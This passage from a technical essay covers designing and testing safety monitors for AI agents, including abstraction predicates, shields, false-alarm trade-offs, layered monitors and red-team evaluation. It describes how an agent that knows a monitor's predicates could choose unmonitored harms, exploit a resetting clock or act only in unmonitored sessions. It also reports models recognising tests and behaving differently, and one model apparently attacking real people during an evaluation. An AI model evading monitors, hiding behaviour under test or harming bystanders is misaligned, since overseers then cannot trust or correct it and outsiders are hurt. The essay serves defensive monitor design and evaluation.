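| Candidate predicate | Witnesses covered | Harmless states caught |
|---|---|---|
| A towel is in the kitchen | 4 of 4 | 180 of 200 |
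| Cloth or paper is within 10 cm of a lit burner | 4 of 4 | 6 of 200 |
| A towel touches a lit burner | 2 of 4 | 0 of 200 |
| A paper bag touches a lit burner | 1 of 4 | 0 of 200 |
| An oven glove is within 5 cm of a lit burner | 1 of 4 | 1 of 200 |

If the builder accepts false alarms on up to 5 percent of the harmless states, the second predicate alone covers everything. If the limit is 1 percent, the last three predicates are needed together. Those three do better on the existing data, but they would miss a paper napkin, which the broader second predicate would catch. A strict limit on false alarms can therefore lead the builder to choose predicates that amount to a list of past accidents.

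Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, turn this choice into an optimisation problem. Let S be the set of concrete states that an agent has visited, and U the unsafe ones among them. The program looks for the smallest set of predicates such that

- at least one predicate covers every state in U;
- the predicates together cover at most a fraction f of the safe states in S.

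Each predicate is a box: a range of values for every coordinate of the state. Ji and Filieri note that f generally can't be zero, because boxes may not fit the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and that a smaller f may require more boxes. When the agent discovers an unsafe state inside a region labelled safe, the program puts a small box around it and splits the region. It also merges neighbours that have the same label and behave almost alike, to keep the number of abstract states down. This leaves the abstraction fine near known dangers and coarse elsewhere.

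The abstraction then guides training. When a statistical test suggests that the agent breaks the safety rule too often, the program picks out small parts of the abstract model in which the agent would exceed the permitted risk. The agent practises in simulations of those parts, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, before it returns to the real task. Ji and Filieri compared this with standard learning methods on four tasks, with ten runs of each:

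| Task | Concrete states | Abstract states | Safe episodes, standard | Safe episodes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with discrete positions | 3,200 | 30 | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| Slippery frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 33.9% | 44.3% |
| Grid with continuous positions | Infinite | 41 | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | Infinite | 149 | 68.1% | 77.5% |

The guided agents earned slightly more reward in the first three tasks and less in the fourth, 0.86 against 0.947. Safety violations fell by about 29 percent on average. Ji and Filieri describe the average effect as a 40.3 percent reduction in violations, but that figure is the average relative increase in safe episodes, and more than half of it comes from the first task, where safe episodes rose by 91 percent. On the two tasks that allowed comparison with an earlier guided method, safe episodes rose by 29.1 percent.

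Even with guidance, between 22.5 and 55.7 percent of episodes ended in a violation, partly because the method initially assumes that every state is safe and can label harm only after encountering it. Ji and Filieri prove that the method will eventually label every reachable unsafe state correctly, but the proof relies on the agent eventually visiting each one. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a family's home, where discovering an unsafe state could mean starting a kitchen fire.

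Boxes work for coordinates but not for facts such as "the agent is deleting a temporary file". Ma and colleagues start with expert-written rules and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain. Their program collects the harmful runs the rules missed and the harmless runs they flagged. It then uses inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples, to find predicates that are common in one group and rare in the other. It tries edits based on those predicates, keeps the best one, and repeats. An edit might turn "block destructive file operations" into "block destructive file operations unless the file is temporary".

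On 291 labelled runs of coding agents and household robots, the rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93 within four or five rounds. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harm that is caught, and 1 is perfect.) False alarms fell by up to 94 percent. But the program can only combine predicates already in the library. If no combination separates a witness from the harmless runs, the builder needs a new predicate, and perhaps a new sensor, to detect that hazard.

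A language model could propose predicates from outside the library. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) tried something similar for the rules of a self-driving system, using a formal grammar to keep the proposals well formed. Some models still produced rules that broke the grammar, and others produced overly cautious rules that risked fitting only the observed data. The paper concludes that a grammar alone does not guarantee safety. A builder should test any proposed predicate, from a person or a program, on witnesses and harmless runs that were not used to choose it.

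### When the rounds don't end

For a system with finitely many states, CEGAR always finishes, because at worst it refines until each abstract state contains a single concrete state. For an infinite system it may run forever, as in the Fibonacci example, where each new fact deals with one more turn of the loop. Piribauer and Zschuppe show that for some systems and some properties, further refinement can keep switching the answer between true and false. This can't happen to a rule of the form "no run ever reaches an unsafe state", which stays proved once any abstraction proves it, though refinement may never produce an abstraction that does.

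The growing number of abstract states is a problem even when it stays finite. Ji and Filieri slow the growth by merging similar states, but a merge based on recorded behaviour may hide a difference that doesn't appear in the recordings.

Repairing blind spots has no natural end. The builder stops when no new witnesses turn up, which may mean that few gaps remain or that nobody is looking in the right place. The towel repair, for example, does not help the monitor detect gas leaks.

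Repair is harder when the agent adapts, because each fix changes which gaps are worth using. If training rewards speed and penalises alarms, an agent that can no longer drop the towel on the burner may learn to drop it on the toaster, which the broad predicate about lit burners also misses. Boetius and Leue describe a related problem in their own method, which repairs an agent together with a learned safety critic (a model that predicts whether a situation will lead to harm). If the critic forgets the first failures while it learns about new ones, the agent can return to its original behaviour and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, they keep the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They haven't tested the method in experiments, but the same advice applies to predicates, so the builder should replay every old witness after each change to the abstraction map.

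### Treating unexplored states as unsafe

A defender of worst-case methods can reply that the trouble starts with Ji and Filieri's first assumption, that unexplored states are safe. If the builder labels them unsafe, a gap in the builder's knowledge causes a false alarm instead of a missed harm. False alarms are much easier to find. A user whose agent refuses to fry an egg will complain, which gives the builder a case to which CEGAR applies.

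Counting unexplored states as unsafe shifts the burden of uncertainty from whoever might get hurt, possibly a neighbour with no say in the matter, to the user and the builder. The user gets less done, and the builder, who is in the best position to reduce the uncertainty, has to answer the complaints. The agent also can't learn about unexplored states by trying them, which is why methods designed for exploration count them as safe.

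The reply works only if a new situation shows up as an unexplored abstract state. After a thousand ordinary dinners, (1,1,0) is the most thoroughly explored state in the kitchen, and it includes the case where a towel is on the burner, so no rule about unexplored abstract states will stop the agent there. The builder would have to measure novelty in something richer than the current predicates, for example by adding the predicate "the camera shows an object near the stove that the software can't identify". This predicate will be wrong fairly often, but because it doesn't name a particular hazard, it can help the monitor detect some hazards that nobody listed.

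For irreversible harm such as a house fire, a builder has good reason to accept the refusals that come with this approach. The builder might at first allow the agent only to boil water on an otherwise clear stove, then allow it to fry once people have watched it do so. Spilled water is easy to clean up, so it makes more sense to let the agent try and to learn from any spill.

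## Deciding how fine the abstraction should be

Each repaired blind spot adds a predicate, so the list grows long as the builder keeps repairing. Extra predicates never make an ideal monitor worse. Given the true probability of harm for every trace, it can ignore a useless predicate and do as well as before, just as merging traces never increases the total variation distance. Extra predicates also never hurt a shield computed from exact transitions, because an action that is safe everywhere in a cell is still safe after the builder splits the cell in two.

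A real monitor has to estimate probabilities from a limited number of recordings, compute them in limited time, and determine whether each predicate holds using sensors and models that make mistakes. All three tasks get harder as the number of predicates grows.

### How useless detail causes false alarms

ProbGuard, the learned monitor behind the kitchen example, adds 1 to the count of every possible transition. Suppose its recordings contain 200 minutes in which the agent was out with the stove on, and the time limit never passed in the following minute. The next abstract state can be back in the kitchen, still out, or past the limit, so the estimated risk of passing the limit is (0 + 1)/(200 + 3), or about 0.5 percent.

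The builder now adds three predicates that have nothing to do with fire: the radio is on, the hall light is on, and the curtains are drawn. Each abstract state splits into eight. If the 200 minutes are spread evenly, each new state gets 25. Any of 24 states can come next, and 8 of those are past the limit, so the estimated risk is 8/(25 + 24), or about 16 percent. The kitchen and the recordings have not changed, but the estimate is 33 times higher. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would raise the alarm whenever the agent stepped outside.

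Using raw counts would cause the opposite error, because with 25 observations and 24 possible successors, many real transitions would get a probability of zero.

### What each predicate costs

Every predicate doubles the number of possible abstract states and quadruples the number of possible transitions between them.

| Predicates | Possible abstract states | Possible transitions |
|---|---|---|
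| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Some combinations can't occur, but the growth is still steep, and recordings have to keep up with it. Wang and Wei use a known bound to work out how much data ProbGuard needs for its stronger guarantee. In its worst case, the number of recorded visits to each abstract state has to be at least

n = (1.1 × B)² × ln(2|S| / δ) / (2ε²)

Here |S| is the number of abstract states, ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and B is the factor by which small errors in single transitions can grow in the long-run probability. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B at its most favourable value, 1, 8 states require about 349 visits each, or 2,800 in total, while 1,024 states require about 642 each, or 658,000 in total. Each state needs its own visits, so rare states take longer to cover, and the states just before an accident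 are often rare. If a state comes up once in a hundred evenings, 349 visits take about 35,000 evenings.

B can matter more than the number of states. In the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the stronger guarantee required between 530 and 100,000 traces. In driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million because the car stayed in the same abstract state for more than 99.9 percent of steps. Suppose a car in such a state has a 0.001 percent chance per step of moving to a safe state and the same chance of moving to an unsafe one. It will eventually end up in the unsafe state half the time. Overestimating the chance of the unsafe move by 0.001 percentage points raises the calculated risk from 50 to 67 percent. Taking ten readings a second instead of one makes every state look more persistent, so an abstraction can also be too fine in time.

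For driving, Wang and Wei therefore fell back on a basic guarantee, which covers only the property the monitor checks and treats unrecorded transitions as impossible. This guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 traces, but their experiments deliberately used only 30 per task or scenario. The monitor was still useful, so a builder can reasonably start with a small set of traces, but can't then claim the guarantee.

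Running time also grows with the number of states. In the household tests, solving ProbGuard's model for each decision took an average of 430 milliseconds. Storing the answers in advance cut this to 5–8 milliseconds for small abstractions, 13 for 8 states, 28 for 16 and under 50 for 32. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of states, 1,024 states would take nearly two seconds. A household agent that already waits for a language model could perhaps tolerate that delay. In driving, a check took about 100 milliseconds, as long as one control cycle, and Wang and Wei suggest checking, for example, once every ten cycles.

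More predicates also mean more chances to get one wrong. If a model evaluates each predicate correctly 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets every predicate right 91 percent of the time with 3 predicates but only 74 percent of the time with 10. A predicate based on a clock reading adds almost no error, while one that depends on recognising a towel in a camera image may add a lot.

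### What happened when researchers varied the detail

Shields give the clearest measurements, because a builder can change the size of the grid cells without changing anything else. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, varied the cell size for several systems, including the bouncing ball, a circuit that raises a voltage and an oil pump. They estimated the transitions by simulating from points in each cell, as UPPAAL COSHY does, then let an agent act at random under the finished shield and checked for unsafe runs. The table gives part of their results.

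| System | Cells | Points per dimension | Time to build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| Bouncing ball | 3,600,000 | 2 | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | No unsafe run |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | Starting state counted as unsafe |
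| Voltage converter | 1,700,000 | 3 | 8 min 59 s | No unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | Starting state counted as unsafe |
| Oil pump | 1,100,000 | 2 | 32 min 15 s | No unsafe run |

If the grid is too coarse, the problem is obvious because the shield counts even the starting state as unsafe and the machine can't be switched on. Running too few simulations is more dangerous because the shield looks fine until something breaks. The two problems can interact, as they did in the voltage converter. With two points per dimension, the coarse grid appeared to work, but adding a third revealed transitions that the first simulation had missed, and the shield then counted the starting state as unsafe. The random agent had found no unsafe run in the first version, so the missing transitions may have been harmless, but a builder can't count on that. For the ball, using four points per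 dimension fixed the unsafe shield in 24 extra seconds, while quadrupling the number of cells took 15 extra minutes.

An exact treatment takes far longer. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues also built a shield for the ball with a tool that over-approximates the transitions, which makes the shield safe by construction. The tool took 41 hours, while simulation with four points per dimension took 19 minutes on the same grid. With cells twice as wide, the tool could not prove that any safe strategy exists.

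Learned monitors are different because too much detail can make them less accurate. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) studied a monitor for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the monitor merges two states if each action's estimate falls in the same interval in both. Wider intervals make the abstraction coarser. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then predicts a violation from the abstract states the run has visited so far.

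As the intervals narrowed, accuracy rose, levelled off and eventually fell. Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of learning from so many abstract states. They had between 2,200 and 4,000 training runs per task, fewer than 300 of them unsafe. These were the levels they chose, with the results on 1,000 new runs:

| Task | Concrete states | Abstract states | Violations predicted |
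|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 424,962 | 1,659 | 99 of 99 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 247,035 | 13,171 | 132 of 132 |
| Drive on a highway | 115,730 | 136 | 40 of 59 |

The best number of abstract states differs by a factor of almost 100 between tasks, so a builder has to measure it for each one. In the highway task, Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried counting how often a run visited each abstract state, which improved accuracy later in the run but raised false alarms from 46 to 67. With counts, even very coarse abstractions scored well on finished runs but were useless in operation, because the estimated risk started above the alarm threshold and fell only as a safe run went on. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore recommend first finding the range of abstraction levels that scores best on finished runs, then choosing the level in that range that gives accurate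 warnings earliest.

This kind of abstraction merges states that the agent values alike, a weakness that accuracy figures may hide. If nothing in training made the kitchen agent's valuations depend on towels, the monitor may treat a towel on the burner and a towel on its hook as the same state at any practical level of detail.

### The threshold is a separate dial

False alarms can come from the threshold θ rather than the abstraction. The builder chooses θ, and the monitor steps in when the probability of staying safe falls below it. Wang and Wei measured the effect of θ on ProbGuard in driving, with the abstraction fixed. The last two columns show the average warning before a collision in two of their scenarios.

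| θ | Safe runs with a false alarm | Warning, left turn | Warning, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s |

A warning 24 seconds before a collision is of little use if the monitor gives the same warning on every safe trip. At 0.3 the warnings are credible, but they come only a third of a second before the collision, which is hardly enough time to avoid a crash on a left turn.

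The threshold can only choose between abstract states, because every situation inside a state gets the same probability. In the left-turn scenario, ProbGuard estimated a 47 percent risk of collision for a slow car when nobody ahead had priority and 57 percent when a vehicle ahead did, so the probabilities of staying safe were 53 and 43 percent. A threshold of 0.3 flags neither state, 0.5 flags the second and 0.7 flags both. Any threshold from 0.44 to 0.52 has the same effect as 0.5. If half of the cars in the first state are in real danger and the rest are not, no threshold will separate them, and the builder needs another predicate.

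To decide whether to adjust the threshold or refine the abstraction, the builder can check which abstract states contain the false alarms and the missed harm. If the two kinds of error fall in different states, a new threshold may help. If they fall in the same state, a new threshold will only exchange one error for the other.

### Cutting where the danger changes

A classifier is excessively sensitive if its answer changes when nothing important has changed. In a safety monitor, this causes false alarms. A classifier is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer has changed. This causes blind spots when the monitor keeps answering "safe".

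Work on image recognition showed that fixing one fault can cause the other. Researchers had trained classifiers to ignore small changes to an image, sometimes with provable guarantees. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87 percent. For 87 percent of the test images, the classifier was guaranteed to label the image correctly and to keep that label after any change that altered no pixel by more than a fixed amount.

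But a change within that limit can turn one digit into another. People saw a new digit in 37 percent of the images altered by an automated method and in 88 percent of those the researchers altered by hand. Across all the altered images, the classifier agreed with people on 60 percent of the automated ones and 12 percent of the hand-altered ones. A classifier that never changed its answer would have scored about the same, so the guaranteed stability itself caused the disagreement. Tramèr and colleagues found that the classifiers most resistant to small changes disagreed with people most often.

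The size of a change doesn't measure its importance. Moving a towel 10 centimetres from the worktop to the burner can start a fire, while moving it two metres from one hook to another makes no difference. A monitor that ignores every movement of up to 10 centimetres misses the fire, and one that reacts to every longer movement raises an alarm about the hooks, so no single limit works for both. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. A builder therefore has to find out where the danger changes and put the boundaries between abstract states there, rather than set one granularity for the whole kitchen.

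Well-placed cuts can save a great deal. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) points out that a rectangular grid often fits badly with the way a system moves, which gives each cell many possible successors and makes the shield too cautious. For the bouncing ball, the obvious grid covers height and speed. Both change constantly while the ball is in the air, but its mechanical energy stays the same between hits and bounces. Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy in their tool UPPAAL COSHY:

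| Grid for the ball | Cells | Time to build | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and height | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Speed and energy | 1,300 | 5 s | 79 |

The last column shows a further reduction. Once the tool has computed a shield, it can merge neighbouring cells that allow the same actions without changing the shield's behaviour. A builder can therefore use a fine grid for the computation and store a much coarser one on the robot. For the stove, "minutes until the agent could be back" may be a better variable than the agent's position and speed, because two agents in different places face nearly the same risk if they could be back in the same time.

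### Counting what the monitor would let through

A monitor's accuracy on recorded accidents is a poor measure of how much room it leaves for harm that hasn't happened yet. In their 2001 work on intrusion detection, Wagner and Dean proposed a way to measure that room. Their monitor follows a model of everything a program can legitimately do and raises an alarm when the program departs from it. At each step of an ordinary run, they counted the potentially dangerous system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) that the monitor would accept next. The average of these counts is called the average branching factor. When it is low, an intruder who took over the program would have few dangerous calls available that don't set off the alarm.

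*Efficient Context-Sensitive Intrusion Detection* (Giffin, Jha and Miller, 2004) uses the average branching factor to compare models of different precision. The coarse model records which calls can follow which, but not where in the program a shared function was entered. It therefore accepts runs that enter the function from one place and return to another, which the real program never does. The precise model tracks where the function was entered, using reports the program sends when it enters and leaves a function. For procmail, a program that sorts email, the average branching factor fell from 14.2 to 0.79. All six test programs improved by about a factor of ten.

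Earlier models of this precision had been too slow to use. In some of Wagner and Dean's experiments, the monitor's updates didn't finish in a reasonable time, and they recommended a less precise model instead. Giffin and colleagues kept the precision and cut the cost by leaving out reports from functions that had made no system call. The running times are in seconds:

| Program | No monitor | Coarse model | Precise, all reports | Precise, relevant reports |
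|---|---|---|---|---|
| procmail | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| gzip | 7.02 | 6.61 | 610.64 | 7.16 |
| cat | 54.65 | 56.32 | 895.67 | 80.78 |

The compression program gzip ran almost 90 times slower with all the reports and 2 percent slower with only the relevant ones. Much of the slowdown came from detail that no security decision depended on. The improvement was smaller for cat, which makes system calls constantly.

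When a coarse model includes extra behaviour, the effect depends on what the model describes. A shield's model describes what might go wrong, so the extra behaviour makes the shield block more, whereas Wagner and Dean's model describes what is allowed and so lets more attacks through. A builder should check which kind of model it is before simplifying it.

To apply the measure in the kitchen, the builder lists dangerous actions, such as putting a towel on a lit burner or turning the flame to full under a pan of oil, and counts how many the monitor would accept at each step of some ordinary evenings. With the three original predicates, the monitor accepts both actions whenever the agent is at the stove. Adding the predicate "cloth or paper is within 10 cm of a lit burner" removes the towel action from the count. The main advantage of this method is that it requires no recorded accidents, but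 it covers only the listed actions.

The figure is also an average, so a low value can hide a step at which the monitor accepts the worst action. Giffin and colleagues note that the calculation divides by the number of events the monitor receives, so a program that sends more events gets a lower figure even if the monitor is no stricter. *A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection* adds that researchers developed such measures for particular groups of detectors. The figure is best for comparing versions of one monitor on the same runs, and the builder should look at the highest counts as well as the average.

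### One fine monitor or two layers

Suppose the builder now has a fine monitor that uses a camera and a large model and takes two seconds per action. The builder could instead put a coarse monitor in front of it, written in ordinary code, which takes 10 milliseconds per action and passes on only the doubtful ones. The following numbers are invented. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful. The fine monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful actions it checks. It raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the harmless actions among the most doubtful 5 percent of actions, and on 1.5 percent of the other harmless actions.

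| Design | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine monitor checks everything | 95 | 1,923 | 55.6 hours |
| Coarse layer passes on 5% of harmless actions and 98 of the 100 harmful ones | 93 | 500 | 3.1 hours |
| Coarse layer passes on 30% of harmless actions and all the harmful ones | 95 | 874 | 17.0 hours |

The third design catches as much harm as the first, with less than half the false alarms and less than a third of the checking time, because the fine monitor no longer checks 70,000 plainly harmless actions and so can't wrongly flag them. The second design takes even less checking time and raises 374 fewer false alarms than the third, but it misses about two more harmful actions. That is roughly 200 false alarms avoided for each additional miss, which might be acceptable if the harm is a scorched towel but not if it is a house fire.

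The comparison between the second and third designs also depends on why harm occurs. The fine monitor never checks actions that the coarse layer labels safe, so the whole system misses any harmful action that the coarse layer mislabels. When harm is accidental, two in a hundred harmful actions get through this way. If training or planning raised that to half, the second design would catch fewer than 50 in a hundred, however good the camera was. The coarse layer should therefore label an action safe only when the builder has a reason that covers every concrete state in the cell, such as "every burner is cold and the agent is carrying nothing that can light one". All other actions should go to the fine monitor, even if they have never caused harm.

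The builder can also send the fine monitor a random 1 percent of the actions that the coarse layer labels safe. In the second design, this adds about half an hour of checking per 100,000 actions. With two harmful actions per 100,000 getting past the coarse layer, the sample would include one about every 5 million actions, so sampling is too slow for finding a rare gap. If the number rose to 50, the sample would include one about every 200,000 actions, so sampling works better as a warning that the agent's behaviour has shifted.

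Two layers also need a rule for what happens during the two seconds spent waiting for the fine monitor. The agent can hold a towel while it waits, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time. The car's coarse layer therefore has to choose a safe action by itself and let the fine monitor relax the restriction afterwards.

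## Testing the monitor against an agent that knows its predicates

A monitor's accident record comes from agents that weren't trying to evade the monitor. An agent that knows the abstraction map can compare the harmful things it could do and pick one that the monitor misses. The relevant measure is then the monitor's worst miss rate over all the harmful behaviour open to the agent, and the average miss rate over past data can be a very poor guide to it.

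### Average and worst-case miss rates

Let m(b) be the probability that the monitor misses the harm when the agent behaves in way b, and let w(b) be the share of past harmful runs that went that way. Then

average miss rate = Σ w(b) × m(b), summed over all behaviours b

worst-case miss rate = the largest m(b) among the harmful behaviours open to the agent

Suppose the kitchen monitor now has the predicate about cloth and paper near a lit burner, but its clock still resets whenever the agent returns. The numbers in this example are invented.

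| How the harm happens | Share of past harmful runs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long absence | 90% | 0% |
| Cloth or paper near a lit burner | 9.9% | 1% |
| Repeated short absences | 0.1% | 100% |

The average miss rate is about 0.2 percent and the worst case is 100 percent. An agent that knows about the clock can raise the rate from the average to the worst case without any change to the monitor. Switching between behaviours from evening to evening can't raise it further, because the miss rate of a mixture is a weighted average of the rates in the table and can't exceed the highest of them. The builder can therefore test behaviours one at a time.

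If the test allows every imaginable behaviour, the worst-case miss rate is nearly always 100 percent, because any list of predicates will leave out some hazard, such as a gas leak. The builder therefore has to specify which behaviours are open to this agent, given its tools, access and skill. An agent that can't keep track of time can't plan its returns around a ten-minute clock, but its successor may be able to.

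### What 300 trials without a miss show

Suppose a builder draws 300 harmful runs at random and the monitor catches every one. If the true miss rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds 0.99 percent. The builder can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1 percent. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: if n trials produce no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

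The limit applies only to the process that produced the runs. If the builder draws 300 runs from the records behind the table, there is a 55 percent chance of seeing no miss. The builder would then correctly conclude that the average miss rate is below 1 percent, but an agent that knew about the clock could still get past the monitor every time. With 3,000 runs, the builder would probably see the repeated absences, but no number of draws will produce a behaviour that never occurred in the records.

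Trials by human testers have a similar weakness, because 300 attempts may contain only a few ideas. If the testers tried 10 ideas 30 times each, it is safer to count 10 trials. Even if those ideas were a random sample of all the ideas such testers might have, and none got through, about a quarter of the rest still could.

### Setting up the test

A sound test has six steps:

1. **State the harm in terms of concrete states**, such as "a pan boils dry" or "something other than food catches fire", and not in terms of the predicates.
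2. **Give the testers the full list of predicates**, including the thresholds and what each sensor measures. The result then doesn't depend on how well the testers guess.
3. **Fix the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance.** The builder tunes the monitor to that rate on ordinary evenings and then leaves it alone. Without this step, a monitor could catch everything by raising the alarm whenever the stove is on.
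4. **Score the runs against ground truth that the monitor does not see.** A thermometer in the pan would do, or a person watching the full recording, who shouldn't know whether the monitor raised an alarm.
5. **Repair the gaps** that the testers find.
6. **Retest with new testers**, who get the revised list, and measure the false-alarm rate again too.

In a simulator, the monitor can log its alarms without stopping the run, which lets the judges see whether harm would have followed. Only runs that end in harm belong in the miss rate. If the testers make 300 attempts but cause harm in only 100, finding no misses puts an upper bound of about 3 percent on the miss rate, instead of 1 percent. An alarm that comes too late to prevent the harm counts as a miss.

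New people need to run the retest because the first team's findings shaped the repair, and replaying that team's runs reveals little about what a new tester would try.

Comparing two teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many gaps remain. Suppose the teams test the same version separately, before anyone repairs it. The first team finds 8 gaps, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's gaps, so its 6 are perhaps half of the total, which would be 12. Together the teams found 10, leaving about 2. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. For monitors the estimate is probably too low, since a gap that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other.

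Developers also test monitors of language-model agents with control evaluations, in which a model plays the adversary under supervision. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5 percent to more than 20 percent depending on how strong the test was. A published miss rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the strength of the test.

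A test of the monitor can also miss places where it isn't switched on. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check six claims about their monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents internally. Two others are that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors are trusted, which is open to doubt when developers build them from their own internal models.

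The share of harm missed also depends on how many sessions the monitor covers. A monitor that catches 99 percent of harm but runs in 95 percent of sessions misses about 6 percent on average. If the agent can tell which sessions have no monitor, it could do harm only in those, and the monitor would miss all of it.

### What a fail and a pass show

A single miss proves that the gap exists, however unusual the tester or the method, but it doesn't show how often an agent would use it.

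An incident in July 2026 is a warning against dismissing a failure because the agent seemed to believe that nothing was real. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

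A pass shows that these testers, with the list and the time they had, found no gap in this version of the monitor at this false-alarm rate. This evidence is useful but limited. It becomes much stronger when combined with an argument that covers every behaviour in a model, such as a shield's proof or the separation condition. The testers can then concentrate on checking the model's assumptions, such as whether the front door ever locks behind the agent.

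Testers who set out to cause harm measure whether harm can get past the monitor. To learn whether the agent would attempt harm unprompted, an evaluator has to watch it do its ordinary work. AISI did this with two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute called the result encouraging but insufficient, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a test and changed their behaviour.

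### Agents that recognise a test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a precedent for this concern. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. Anthropic's researchers then partly suppressed the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 percent, so the original score had mostly measured how well the model recognised tests.

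Newer models consider even more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of cases.

A model can think it may be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that Anthropic obtained with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. This is a serious omission, because the 43 percent would include both transcripts where the model handles a test file more carefully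 and transcripts where it hides a theft.

In the kitchen example, such an agent has its own predicate, "this is a test", which is true in every trial the builder runs and false in nearly every real dinner. The rule of three then gives a limit only for an agent that thinks someone is testing it, and more trials of the same kind don't extend that limit to the agent at real dinners.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews. The experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour give any meaningful evidence. This doubt applies mainly to tests that find no misbehaviour, since an agent that misbehaves despite suspecting a test has still misbehaved. It also applies less to testers who are supposed to cause harm, because they know they are in a test and have reason to try. A model in that role might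 still hold back, so a builder shouldn't rely on models alone as testers.

### Hiding or varying the map

Keeping the map secret from the agent makes gaps harder to find, but secrecy is a poor main defence. Warnings can reveal predicates, as ProbGuard's do. Descriptions of monitors can also reach a model through its training data, and the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* reports that such data changes how models behave under monitors and tests. The builder usually can't tell when the agent has learned the map, and the miss rate can rise from the average to the worst case while the alarm log appears to improve.

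Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, addressed a similar question in cryptography in 1883, when he argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key makes a good secret because its owner can replace it at once, while replacing a monitor's predicates may take new sensors, new recordings and a new round of tests. Keeping the predicates secret also shuts out people who would have found the gaps and reported them.

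So the builder should measure the miss rate with testers who have the monitor's list of predicates, and should not rely on the list's secrecy in any claim about safety. Keeping the list off the public web is still sensible.

Varying the map is more effective than hiding it. Suppose the robot's processor can run only one of two extra sets of predicates, and the monitor picks one at random each evening without revealing the choice to the agent.

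| Harm | Set A: total time away | Set B: objects near the burner |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated short absences | Caught | Missed |
| Towel on a lit burner | Missed | Caught |
| Gas leak | Missed | Missed |

If the monitor always used set A, an agent that knew this could burn towels every evening without being caught. If the monitor chooses a set at random, it catches each of the first two harms half the time, and knowing both sets doesn't help the agent predict which one is running. But the monitor always misses the gas leak, because neither set detects it. Running both sets together would catch the first two harms every evening, so a builder should choose between them at random only if there isn't enough computing power to run both.

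### How often to audit

A person who audits the full records of randomly chosen runs doesn't use the map, so knowing the map gives the agent no advantage.

Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game. The agent can cause harm that the monitor misses. It gains g if nobody sees the harm and loses L if an auditor catches it, and it gets zero if it behaves. If the auditor examines a random share q of all runs, a harmful run earns the agent on average

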